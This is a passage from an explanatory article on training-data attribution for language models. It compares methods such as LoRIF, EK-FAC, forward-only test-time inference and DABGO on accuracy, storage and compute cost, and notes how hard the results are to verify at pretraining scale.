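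Accuracy is the LDS for GPT-2 small. For the other models, it is the rise in the answer's probability after one training step on the top examples. The settings for this measure differ between models, so accuracy can be compared only within the same model. EK-FAC scored 0.39 on GPT-2 small, better than either method, and stored 2.1 GiB, but took 20 hours to process the same 487 questions.

Li and colleagues also checked LoRIF against leave-one-out retraining, which researchers rarely do for language models. On a task with 1,024 training examples, they removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated each comparison with 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. Both are well above chance but too low to rely on the score of a single example.

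LoRIF still requires an initial pass through the training data. Building the most accurate index took 72 hours on one H200 GPU for OLMo 3, and 200 hours on two H200s for Apertus. Both indexes cover only fine-tuning data, with long examples cut short.

### Doing the work in advance

If a model will answer billions of questions, it may make sense to do more work beforehand to reduce the work for each question. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) continue training a trained model twice for each training example, once with slightly more weight on the example and once with slightly less. They store the two resulting shifts in the parameters. To find the example's influence on a new question, they run the model with each shift and compare the outputs. This takes two forward passes (the calculation a model does to make a prediction) and no gradients.

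Each stored shift is as large as the model, which is 16 GB for 8 billion parameters, so storing one for every example brings back the original storage problem. The preparation is also slow, because accuracy in Ma and Nyarko's tests kept improving until about 200 training steps per example. The method seems better suited to a few large sources, and they mention using it to pay a publisher whose articles contributed to a model's answers. Twenty sources would require 40 forward passes per question. But removing a whole source is a much larger change than removing one example, and they did not test it.

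They tested the method only on a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters. The method's LDS was about 0.49, but its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was about 0.02. It therefore predicted the effect of removing half the data fairly well, but barely predicted the effect of removing one image. The other methods they compared did no better.

### Training on the question instead

Another group of methods reverses the roles of the question and the training example. Moving the parameters a small distance s in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z_test) changes the loss on training example z by about

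−s ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test).

Since H is symmetric, this equals s times the influence of z on the test loss. One can therefore train the model briefly on the question and answer, then check which training examples it predicts differently.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to whole passages written by a model. Its method, DABGO, trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the passage more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then ranks the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it does not show whether an example made the passage more or less likely.

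DABGO stores no training gradients, but every question requires two forward passes through the whole corpus, which is reasonable for one important question but not for a thousand. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much work as a forward pass, so answering a question takes about two-thirds as much work as building a gradient index.

Berdoz and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens from Wikipedia and tested DABGO on 25 generated passages. One training step on DABGO's top ten examples changed a passage's likelihood, up or down, by an average of 78 per cent. The figure was 57 per cent for BM25, 30 for Gecko and 9 for both TrackStar and random examples. They also ran a small check with four passages from a second model, trained on books. Removing DABGO's top examples and retraining raised the loss more than removing those chosen by the other methods.

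These results conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, who found that TrackStar's passages changed the model's predictions more than BM25's did. Berdoz and colleagues used a much smaller model, left out the correction for components that the questions share, and counted changes in both directions. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Until someone tests the methods on the same large model, the claim that text search finds less influential passages rests mainly on Chang and colleagues' experiments with short factual questions.

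### What is affordable

A university group with a modern GPU can now trace a model's answers to examples in its fine-tuning set. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and 2.2 million examples, LoRIF takes three days to build an index of less than a terabyte and can then process 1,000 queries in eight minutes.

Llama 3's pretraining data contain 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times as many as TrackStar searched. At LoGra's speed, computing their gradients for the 8-billion-parameter version would take almost 900,000 GPU-hours and cost about $3.5 million at the same hourly price. An index with as many numbers per token as TrackStar's would take up about 8 petabytes. A leading AI company could afford this, but few other groups could.

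Outside researchers often lack the training data as well. Choe and colleagues had to assume that most of the web text they searched was in Llama 3's training set. OLMo 3 and Apertus were practical choices for testing LoRIF partly because their developers had published the models and the fine-tuning data.

Even a company with the money and the data would have trouble checking the results. Chang and colleagues ruled out retraining their 8-billion-parameter model because it would take too much computation, and Li and colleagues left pretraining-scale tests to future work.
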